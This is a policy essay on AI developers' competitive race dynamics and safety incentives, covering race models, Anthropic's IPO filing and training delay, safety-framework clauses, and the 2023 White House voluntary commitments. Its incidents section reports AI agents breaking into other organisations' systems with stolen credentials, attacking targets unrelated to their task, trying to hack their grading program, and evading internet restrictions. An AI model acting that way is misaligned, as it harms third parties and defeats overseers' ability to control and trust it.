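Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. They compared teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams with full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if the teams know nothing, 33 percent if each knows only its own capability, and about 42 percent if everything is public. A team that knows nothing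 gains only a slightly better chance of winning by reducing safety, while a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to reduce safety to stay ahead.

The order can change. When enmity is low and risk-taking matters much more than skill, public information can be safer than private information.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain in that model, so it would be a mistake to conclude that developers should keep their progress secret. The result likely differs from Armstrong's because his teams choose once and make no agreements. Companies that want to slow down together need to see whether the others are slowing down too.

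### What the race model leaves out

The model is deliberately crude. It has one finishing line and no regulators or customers, and the loser benefits only to the extent that it values a rival's success. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster harms every firm equally. A company that expected to suffer more from its own accident than from a rival's would take more care than the formula implies.

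The model also treats precautions purely as a disadvantage. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter replied that teams may need some safety for their systems to be effective in the real world. This is a fair point about current AI models, since customers pay for software that does what they ask, and making a model follow instructions better improves the product. That assumption is more realistic for precautions that customers don't notice, such as long tests for weapons knowledge or better protection of model weights.

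Racing can be dangerous even if no developer skimps on safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which each developer has a "safety range", the level of capability that it can handle safely. Safety research extends this range. When companies race, they move through each level of capability faster, so researchers have less time to study the systems at that level before the next ones arrive. A developer could keep spending the same share of its budget on safety and still build systems beyond its safety range.

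A developer may also underinvest in safety for reasons other than competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard* separates the contest for first place from discounting (caring less about later outcomes) and from harm that falls on others. A company without rivals could still be careless for either of the last two reasons, so ending a race would not guarantee a safe developer.

### When rivals can cooperate

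In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, agree that rivalry can reduce safety, but they don't think it has to. They point out that drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet do not generally race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make a drug company pay for more of the harm its products cause.

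They describe AI safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them took care but each has a reason not to. A company "cooperates" if it keeps up an acceptable investment in responsible development. It can do this and still compete on everything else. Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- High trust: each company thinks the others are likely to cooperate.
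- Shared upside: companies gain a lot when all of them cooperate.
- Low exposure: a company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much.
- Low advantage: a company that defects while others cooperate doesn't gain much.
- Shared downside: companies do badly when nobody cooperates.

The conditions come from a simple comparison. Let p be the probability that the rival cooperates. Let a company's payoff be a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone, and d if both defect. The company should cooperate if

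p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Suppose each company gets 4 if both cooperate (a), 0 if it cooperates alone (b), 5 if it defects alone (c) and 1 if both defect (d). Each does better by defecting, whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer 4 each to 1 each. If lawsuits and lost customers reduce the payoff for defecting alone to 3, cooperation becomes the better choice for any company that thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to cooperate. A law can therefore change behaviour without making carelessness ruinous, provided that the companies trust each other to some extent.

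Trust between rival developers is hard to establish. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, companies cooperate to varying degrees, may neglect safety unintentionally, and can't always tell whether a rival has kept an agreement. Outside enforcement seems to help. They report that the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body has done better than the chemical industry's, perhaps because a federal regulator can monitor the nuclear body's programme and punish violations.

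Askell and colleagues also question whether there is much of a race. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in many markets they do better than the first company. If this is true of AI, developers gain less from speed, and competition puts less pressure on safety. They leave the question open and limit their analysis to cases where being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

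### Revenue that depends on the newest model

Anthropic's finances suggest that a new model brings a real but short-lived advantage. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, on 26 October. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic told investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious competitors.

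The 80 percent figure somewhat overstates what a delay would cost. Many customers who moved to the newest Claude model would have kept paying for the previous one if Anthropic had released nothing. They would leave only if another company offered a better or cheaper model, and several do. Yeni Şafak reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI nor Google has kept the lead in paid models for long.

Cheap rivals add to the pressure, especially open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that these models trail closed ones by only about four months. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI cut its prices by 80 percent in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20 percent in September. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than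 half of the text traffic in August, up from 13 percent in April.

Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of customer spending on Vercel. Buyers evidently pay much more for the best model, so a company that falls a few months behind must then compete with rivals that charge half as much.

### Spending that assumes growth

Frontier developers also commit large sums to their suppliers years in advance. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion for chips and servers since late 2025, nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. The blogger Zvi gives a total of roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The two figures probably count different things, since Yeni Şafak says planned and cancellable contracts could nearly double its total.

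Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. It also agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business and a direct rival, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Many of these costs are fixed, while Anthropic's income depends mostly on how much customers use its models. If it grows more slowly than it expects, it could run short of cash and be more likely to default, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains.

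Anthropic can easily afford a delay of a few weeks. It had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June and made a small operating profit in the second quarter, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Its listing on 19 November raised another $81 billion, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A slowdown of several years would be harder to afford, because the contracts make sense only if the company keeps growing quickly.

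In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said that Anthropic wants investors to pay for a race towards more autonomous AI even though it admits that safety may not keep up. Zvi concludes from the prospectus that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI help build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic's safety staff regard the same process as one of the main dangers.

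### The government as a customer

A large customer can push a developer to drop a safety limit, as the federal government did in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei publicly explained the refusal on 26 February. Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. He declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

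OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within about a day and said that the agreement kept similar limits. Anthropic sued, and in October it still listed the Pentagon among its business risks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*.

This is close to what Askell and colleagues mean by exposure, where a company that holds to a limit alone may lose the business to a competitor. Anthropic could bear the cost, though. Yeni Şafak reports that its revenue grew 145 percent in the second quarter, just after the dispute began. A smaller company that depended on military contracts would have found it much harder to refuse. The dispute also complicates the idea that Washington wants both leadership and safety from developers, since officials punished Anthropic for a restriction it defended partly on safety grounds.

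### Competition written into safety policies

Some developers' safety frameworks include provisions about their rivals. These frameworks are published policies in which a company states what risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a danger threshold.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying it may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

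OpenAI had once promised nearly the opposite. In a 2018 statement that Askell and colleagues quote, it said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the 2018 promise concerned a careful rival and the 2025 clause concerns a careless one. But by 2025 OpenAI had gone from describing how it would leave a race to describing how it might stay in one.

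Anthropic changed its framework more drastically. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause if the company could not make a more capable model adequately safe. Anthropic would now consider holding back if it had a significant lead, but would not promise to do so if a competitor was close. It argued that some future safeguards may be difficult or impossible without collective action across the industry (Askayo, 2026, *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*).

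This company policy nearly matches the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*, because the amount of caution depends on the size of the lead.

There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If a careful developer stops while the others continue, the world gets its most advanced models from less careful companies, and the careful one loses its influence. A clause also limits what a company risks by adopting strict rules, so the company might agree to stricter ones than it otherwise would.

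When several developers have clauses like these, each can relax its precautions because another has, and the least careful company sets the standard for everyone. Armstrong and colleagues expected something similar, a ratchet in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others. OpenAI's requirement to announce any adjustment is a useful check because outsiders could dispute the company's reasons. Anthropic's condition is looser because the company itself judges whether its lead is significant.

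### Incidents and lawsuits

In the summer of 2026 developers had strong new reasons for caution. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic searched the records of 141,000 test runs and reported that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations. Meta blamed a misconfiguration during testing by an outside firm, and Google disclosed its case only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

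In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive described OpenAI's agents as a swarm that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program grading it. The agents did little damage, but their behaviour was alarming. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computing power.

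An incident at one AI developer can hurt the others. Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident involving any frontier AI could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This gives developers a reason to want safety across the industry, but a weaker reason for each to spend money on its own safety, because much of the benefit goes to its competitors.

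Lawsuits are better targeted, since the company that caused the harm pays. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him. They also alleged that OpenAI had brought forward the release of GPT-4o to get ahead of a Google announcement and had squeezed months of safety testing into a week. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the death. If courts accept that kind of argument, rushing a release because of a rival could itself become expensive.

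But no court can make a company pay more than it has. Askell and colleagues observe that a firm may give too little weight to a catastrophe if bankruptcy limits how much the firm can lose. The threat of a lawsuit therefore works best against harms that are frequent enough to sue over and small enough for the company to compensate, and worst against the disasters Amodei had in mind.

### The call to slow down

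Staff can also put pressure on a developer, because skilled researchers are scarce and can leave. Employees backed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei linked to its website in his September essay.

He gave two reasons for slowing AI progress. The first, he wrote, was that progress had become drastically faster since about that summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an understanding with authoritarian states, including China. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access, and he said the other proposals needed coordination with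 others.

Amodei thought the pause that campaigners asked for in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. *Against racing to AGI* makes a similar argument, that time is valuable because researchers learn from the systems they have. The weakness of this argument is that people can always say the next models will be more informative, so a company needs to state in advance what it hopes to learn from a delay and how it will know when it has learned enough.

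Amodei has long believed that competition can also raise standards, in what he calls a race to the top. He explains how this works in recruitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Other developers then become "much more interested" in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that a safety-minded company in the lead also speeds up everyone else.

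Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruitment method but thinks Anthropic's idea of the top is still woefully inadequate. If so, getting competitors to copy it achieves too little to justify speeding up the race. The strength of the effect is hard to judge because the main evidence is Amodei's own account.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work several times in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run for a time. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and would not run them with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers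 had concerns. KTVU reports that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

A simple race model would not predict this, because OpenAI had close competitors and strong commercial reasons to continue. But in *Racing to the Precipice*, the only accident is the final disaster, so teams never get the warnings that real developers do. An incident that makes headlines changes what a company stands to lose, though it is unclear how long the effect lasts once the publicity fades.

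### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its makers intend). IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that he said no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if this work had not gone well enough by January. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted the use of one model inside the company.

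Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to develop more powerful successors, so that researchers can examine it first. During the wait, staff may still use the model for safety, security and alignment work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race this close, according to Freedom Bunker. Six weeks is about a third of the four-month gap that Epoch estimates between open and closed models. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

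The most detailed sceptical account is Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company had also told investors in October, before the headlines appeared, that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. Meanwhile, it continued to release new Claude models to customers, on 22 September and 9 November. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

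Tech Trenches nevertheless accepts that Anthropic probably moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. For the same reason, the October disclosure is good evidence of the delay, but it doesn't show whether the delay was long enough to be costly or whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November anyway. With an employee's access, the embedded evaluators could see the training schedule and say whether the date had really changed, if Anthropic lets them publish what they find.

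Others think six weeks is far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

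Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In the race model's terms, he has low enmity towards other American developers and very high enmity towards the Chinese government. His position depends on the American lead over China being long enough for a useful slowdown at home. Lifland objects that the safety work may take longer than the lead lasts, and neither of them can say with much confidence how long the work will take.

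### Do calls for regulation protect incumbents?

After Amodei's November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, echoed the suspicion Vance had voiced in Paris about dominant companies that ask for safety rules. Freedom Bunker reports his view that regulating frontier labs, which can "afford armies of lawyers", would let incumbents write the rules and keep new competitors out.

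Amodei's proposals could help Anthropic. Besides the waiting period, he wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and power for regulators to block a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability without matching safeguards. Such a rule might be hardest on open-weight developers, who can't withdraw a model or monitor its users once people have downloaded it. Those developers are also the ones pushing Anthropic's prices down. A rule that applies only to frontier models also spares small companies only until they grow large enough to compete, when they have to pay for the same auditors and lawyers as their established rivals.

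An agreed slowdown can also look like a cartel, because competitors would be agreeing to produce less. Amodei admitted in September that some useful forms of coordination would be legally challenging and would need government support. Askell and colleagues distinguish a safety pact from a cartel by whether the competition it limits benefits the public. Customers benefit from a price war, so companies that agree to end one are acting against the public. But when companies race to cut precautions, some of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, so an agreement to stop can leave the public better off.

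Anthropic's proposals would restrict Anthropic itself, which also counts in its favour. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier mainly restricts the leading companies and gives others time to catch up. Anthropic has told investors that its safety measures may cause it to lose ground to competitors. A company that only wanted to keep others out would more likely propose expensive paperwork requirements that it already meets.

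None of this shows that its motives are pure, since a company can believe in a rule and also profit from it. A better way to judge a particular rule is by its effect on a new competitor. Testing models for weapons and hacking ability would be a modest burden for any company that can afford to train a frontier model, provided the standard is published and the regulator has a deadline for its decision. A licence that officials could delay indefinitely would help the companies already in the market much more, because it could keep new competitors out.

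Le Pogam has another objection, which applies even if Anthropic is completely sincere. He says that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. A regulator could be incompetent or use its power against a company that had displeased the government. Anthropic has more reason than most to take that risk seriously after its dispute with the Department of War. But someone has to decide whether a dangerous model goes ahead, and at present that is usually the company that stands to profit from it.

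## How the framing shaped the 2023 commitments

In May 2023 the head of OpenAI proposed giving that decision to a government agency, and senators of both parties liked the idea of such an agency. Two months later the White House announced eight voluntary commitments, which left the decision with the companies.

### From a proposed pause to eight promises

The first and most drastic proposal came in an open letter of 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by every key developer, with a government moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit. The institute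 also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-made content and liability for harm. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter, but the labs did not pause.

Biden and Harris called in the four chief executives on 4 May. According to the White House (2023), they discussed openness about AI systems, how to check that the systems are safe, and how to protect them from attackers. The chief executives promised only to keep talking to the administration, but all three subjects returned in the July commitments. Harris said after the meeting that companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *White House Announces Initiatives to Promote “Responsible” AI Innovation* (2023).

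Sam Altman of OpenAI made the licensing proposal at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May. He said the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for models above a capability threshold, as Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records. He also said he would create an agency that could take away licences and make companies comply with safety standards, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) adds that the agency could be American or global.

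Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. In her view, this would reduce the risks "without hindering innovation". Under her plan, most duties would fall on whoever puts AI to a risky use, such as a hospital or a bank, and the company that trained the underlying model may have few. Under Altman's plan, a frontier developer's duties would begin before it releases a powerful model, regardless of what customers later do with it.

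Senators Dick Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker supported the idea of a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, told the industry that it didn't have to wait for Congress. He hoped it would act voluntarily, which he thought many social media companies had failed to do. Congress never created the agency. When Altman next testified, in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow American AI down, Fortune (2025) reported.

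On 21 July 2023 Biden announced that seven companies had agreed to the commitments. Anthropic and Inflection sent their chief executives, Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI sent their presidents, and Amazon sent the head of its cloud business, according to a press pool report from the American Presidency Project (2023). Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023) credits the administration with crafting the text but also describes the industry coming together "to hammer out concrete steps". The White House therefore probably drafted the text and gave the companies some chance to change it. The White House had also consulted 20 foreign governments.

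Eight more companies signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, after it launched its Apple Intelligence product, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

The pause letter, Altman's plan and the commitments all applied to the most capable models, but they differed in what they would make a developer do:

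| Proposal | Models covered | What the developer does | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | More powerful than GPT-4 | Stops training for at least six months | Governments, if the labs refuse |
| Altman's licensing plan, May 2023 | Above a set level of capability | Gets a licence and meets safety standards | A new agency |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | More powerful than any model then on release | Tests the model, guards it and reports on it | Nobody in particular |

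The letter would have stopped developers from training a successor to GPT-4 that summer, but the commitments did not require them to wait.

### What each commitment asks

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the commitments. It groups the first two under safety, the next two under security, and the last four under trust.

1. Red-teaming. Companies agree that their own staff and outside experts will try to make new models fail or do harm. They must give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the use of tools and control of physical systems, self-copying, and societal risks such as discrimination. There is no common set of tests, as WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* points out. There is no pass mark either, so a company could get an alarming result and release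 the model anyway. The promise covers "major public releases", which leaves out a model that a company uses only in-house.

2. Sharing information. Companies agree to set up or join a forum for common safety standards, and to "work toward" sharing what they learn about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. They decide what to share and when.

3. Guarding model weights. Companies agree to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff who need it, and run a programme to detect insider threats. The yardstick is the protection that the company already gives its most valuable trade secrets. A firm with weak security could meet it and still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service.

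4. Rewarding outsiders who find flaws. Companies agree to offer bounties, contests or prizes, or to add AI systems to the bug-bounty schemes they already run. They don't promise to fix what people report, or to fix it by any date.

5. Marking AI-made content. Companies agree to develop watermarks or records of origin for audio and images, along with tools that can tell whether their system made a particular piece of content. Text is exempt. The watermarking duty applies to systems introduced after the company has developed a watermarking method, and there is no deadline for developing one.

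6. Public reporting. For each significant new model, companies agree to publish their safety evaluations, the model's serious limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of tests of its fitness for release. They can withhold details of dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish. The White House did not specify how detailed a report has to be or whether it must appear before the model does.

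7. Research on societal risks. Companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. With no budget, staffing level or research question attached, it is hard to think of a large company that couldn't claim to comply.

8. AI for society's greatest challenges. Companies agree to support the development of frontier systems that help with problems such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats, and to support education and training. They don't have to spend any particular amount.

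The most dangerous omission concerns open-weight models. The White House wrote in its summary that the companies agreed weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (Scharre, Depp and Fist, 2023), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, called this line a "gaping hole". A company can consider the risks, publish its weights and still keep the promise, and anyone can then retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Meta released Llama 2 in the week of the signing, and an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day. Meta was one of the seven companies whose agreement the White House needed, so the White House probably could not have secured a ban on releasing weights.

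### Which models the commitments covered

Five of the eight commitments apply only to models "within scope": those on red-teaming, protecting model weights, bounties, watermarks and public reports. The other three, on sharing information, societal research and society's great challenges, have no such limit. The White House defined that scope differently in July and September.

The July commitments covered models that were "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples of released models that a new one would have to surpass. The White House's September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compares a new model with the best one the signing company itself has produced.

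The word "current" makes the July clause ambiguous. It could mean the frontier of July 2023 or the frontier on the day a new model comes out, which keeps rising. Suppose that in summer 2023, on a made-up scale of overall power, the best released model scores 100 and a smaller developer's best model scores 60. The September clause has the same ambiguity, and the table assumes that it refers to the company's best model when the new one comes out.

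| New model | July clause, frontier fixed in 2023 | July clause, frontier rising | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader goes from 100 to 120 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The smaller developer goes from 60 to 80 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Later, with the best released model at 150, the smaller developer goes from 80 to 110 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| The leader, whose best model is at 150, adds a cheaper one at 130 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
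| Either company goes on selling a model from before it signed | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

If the frontier is fixed at its July 2023 level, the clause covers few models at first but almost every serious model within a few years. If the frontier rises as models improve, the clause covers only models that surpass all earlier ones, so a company that is always second never has to red-team anything. The list of named models suggests a fixed frontier. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, a law firm's analysis from the time, read the clause as covering the next generation of models, which fits either interpretation.

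The September clause is much better at covering companies that are still catching up. It is probably there because few of the eight new signatories were likely to beat GPT-4 soon, so most of them would have promised very little under the July wording. But it compares a new model with the best one the company has "produced", whereas the July examples were all released models. A developer with a stronger unreleased model could therefore argue that a weaker one it puts on sale is out of scope. The White House didn't say whether the new clause also replaced the old one for the first seven companies.

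The duties became looser in September, even as their scope widened for most companies. The White House added that companies would red-team for each danger "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and that they would test and share information consistently with privacy laws and their contracts. It also recognised that companies' responsibilities depend on their role. This was reasonable for Nvidia, which mostly sells chips, or Salesforce, which sells business software, but it gave every new signatory another way to argue that a particular promise didn't apply to it.

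Some limit was defensible on grounds of risk, since a much stronger model may have new dangers. Tim Fist, one of Scharre's colleagues, agreed that frontier systems were an important category to regulate. He also thought it would be nearly impossible to get pledges from everyone who makes narrower systems, because there are so many. But risk doesn't explain why a newcomer should be free to release an untested model as strong as GPT-4, which the July clause allowed. The clause also spared every company from retesting or withdrawing anything it was already selling.

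### Innovation inside a safety document

In its July summary, the White House wrote that it wanted to ensure "that innovation doesn't come at the expense of Americans' rights and safety". This wording implies a trade-off and, read strictly, gives safety priority whenever the two conflict. Yet none of the eight commitments commits a company to delaying or cancelling a model. Red-teaming combined with public reporting comes closest, because a company that has to publish bad test results may prefer not to release the model. That effect depends on the company publishing in time and the public caring about the results.

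Other passages describe safety as helping innovation. The first commitment presents red-teaming as essential for "building successful products", for public confidence in AI and for national security. Officials had made much the same arguments for years, and here companies accepted them as reasons for a specific kind of test. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, took a third position, telling NPR that American companies had a responsibility to keep leading the world in innovation and an "equal responsibility" to make their products safe, according to WFDD, a public radio station. Calling the responsibilities equal leaves open what a company should do when it has found a problem and a rival is about to launch.

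The eighth commitment most reflects the innovation side. In a list of promises about preventing harm, companies also promise to "develop and deploy" more frontier AI. A serious argument for including this is that if AI can detect cancers earlier, slow development also lets people come to harm, and a company that works only on profitable chatbots may neglect such uses. But competition was already pushing these companies to build frontier systems as fast as they could, so the promise would have changed more if it had required them to use some of their computing power for medical or climate research they wouldn't otherwise have done.

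Under the clause on duration, however, companies "intend" to keep their promises only until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force." The White House was telling companies that it expected law to follow, and it described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The clause also benefited companies by letting them avoid two sets of duties on the same subject.

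It is less clear when the commitments end. Nobody has the job of deciding whether a new rule covers "substantially the same issues", or whether a state law counts. A rule on watermarks might end one commitment or all eight. Wang and colleagues note that the Trump administration did not undo the commitments when it rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. Without new regulation, they have no end date, although a company that only intends to do something can change its mind.

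### Why the promises were voluntary

The White House may have chosen pledges because Biden lacked the legal power to do more, or because he wanted something in place quickly. Both explanations are at least as plausible as a reluctance to slow the industry down. One way to compare the three is to ask whether Biden would still have sought pledges if Congress had already authorized him to require safety tests.

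The legal explanation suggests that he would not, and it has the best evidence. WilmerHale reports that on the day of the announcement, Zients said the administration would push Congress for "regulatory authority to hold the private sector accountable" and to make the companies' actions last. Biden said that managing AI's risks would take "some new laws, regulations, and oversight", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Michael Depp, another of Scharre's colleagues, thought moving beyond voluntary measures would require Congress to act.

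Asking Congress for power commits a president to little, especially if he doubts he will get it, so Biden's use of the powers he already had is better evidence of what he wanted. Three months after the commitments, he placed some binding requirements on developers through Executive Order 14110. This counts against the idea that he preferred pledges on principle. It also means that he had some authority to bind developers, so legal limits can't fully explain his reliance on pledges.

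The need for speed explains much of the rest. Zients said one lesson of social media was that "we've got to move fast". The signing came 78 days after the May meeting, and even an agency with clear legal powers usually needs longer than that to make a rule. When the next eight companies signed, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action". But haste is a weaker explanation for why the government kept relying on pledges. Apple signed a year after the first companies, when the emergency was over and there was still no statute. By then the White House was calling the pledges "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation", which doesn't suggest a temporary measure.

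The innovation-versus-safety framing probably did not decide the choice of pledges over law. If it had, officials would probably have argued that pledges were better because law would hold companies back. Trump argued for self-regulation in 2026, but in July 2023 Biden and Zients said nearly the opposite. Blumenthal had also told the May hearing that "sensible safeguards are not in opposition to innovation", in arguing that companies should be required to test their systems. The belief that safety and innovation go together is compatible with both pledges and statutes.

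The framing may have worked indirectly, by making Congress slower to pass a law. If enough members feared that rules would hurt American companies, that fear helps explain why Biden had so little authority. The May hearing is only weak evidence for this. Montgomery warned against slamming "the brakes on innovation", but four senators supported a new agency, and Durbin attributed delay to the Senate's founders, who he said designed it to slow things down.

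Politics also played a part. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the administration wanted to be seen acting on AI while Congress debated. A signing ceremony with famous companies serves that purpose regardless of what the companies promise.

Most likely, the lack of a statute ruled out a general testing law that summer, and urgency made pledges attractive in the meantime. The framing had more influence on what the pledges contained than on the choice to use them, since neither legal weakness nor haste required the White House to exempt every existing product or to include a promise to build more frontier AI. But the companies' power to refuse to sign is another possible explanation for the content. A text that seven competitors will all accept tends to place little burden on any of them, regardless of anyone's beliefs about innovation.

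### Objections at the time

EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) complains that the administration gave no way to enforce the commitments, and calls on Congress and federal regulators for enforceable rules. Conservatives made a similar complaint. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the pledge was "toothless" and that everything would "continue on essentially as normal". Biden, by contrast, called the commitments "real" and "concrete" at the ceremony.

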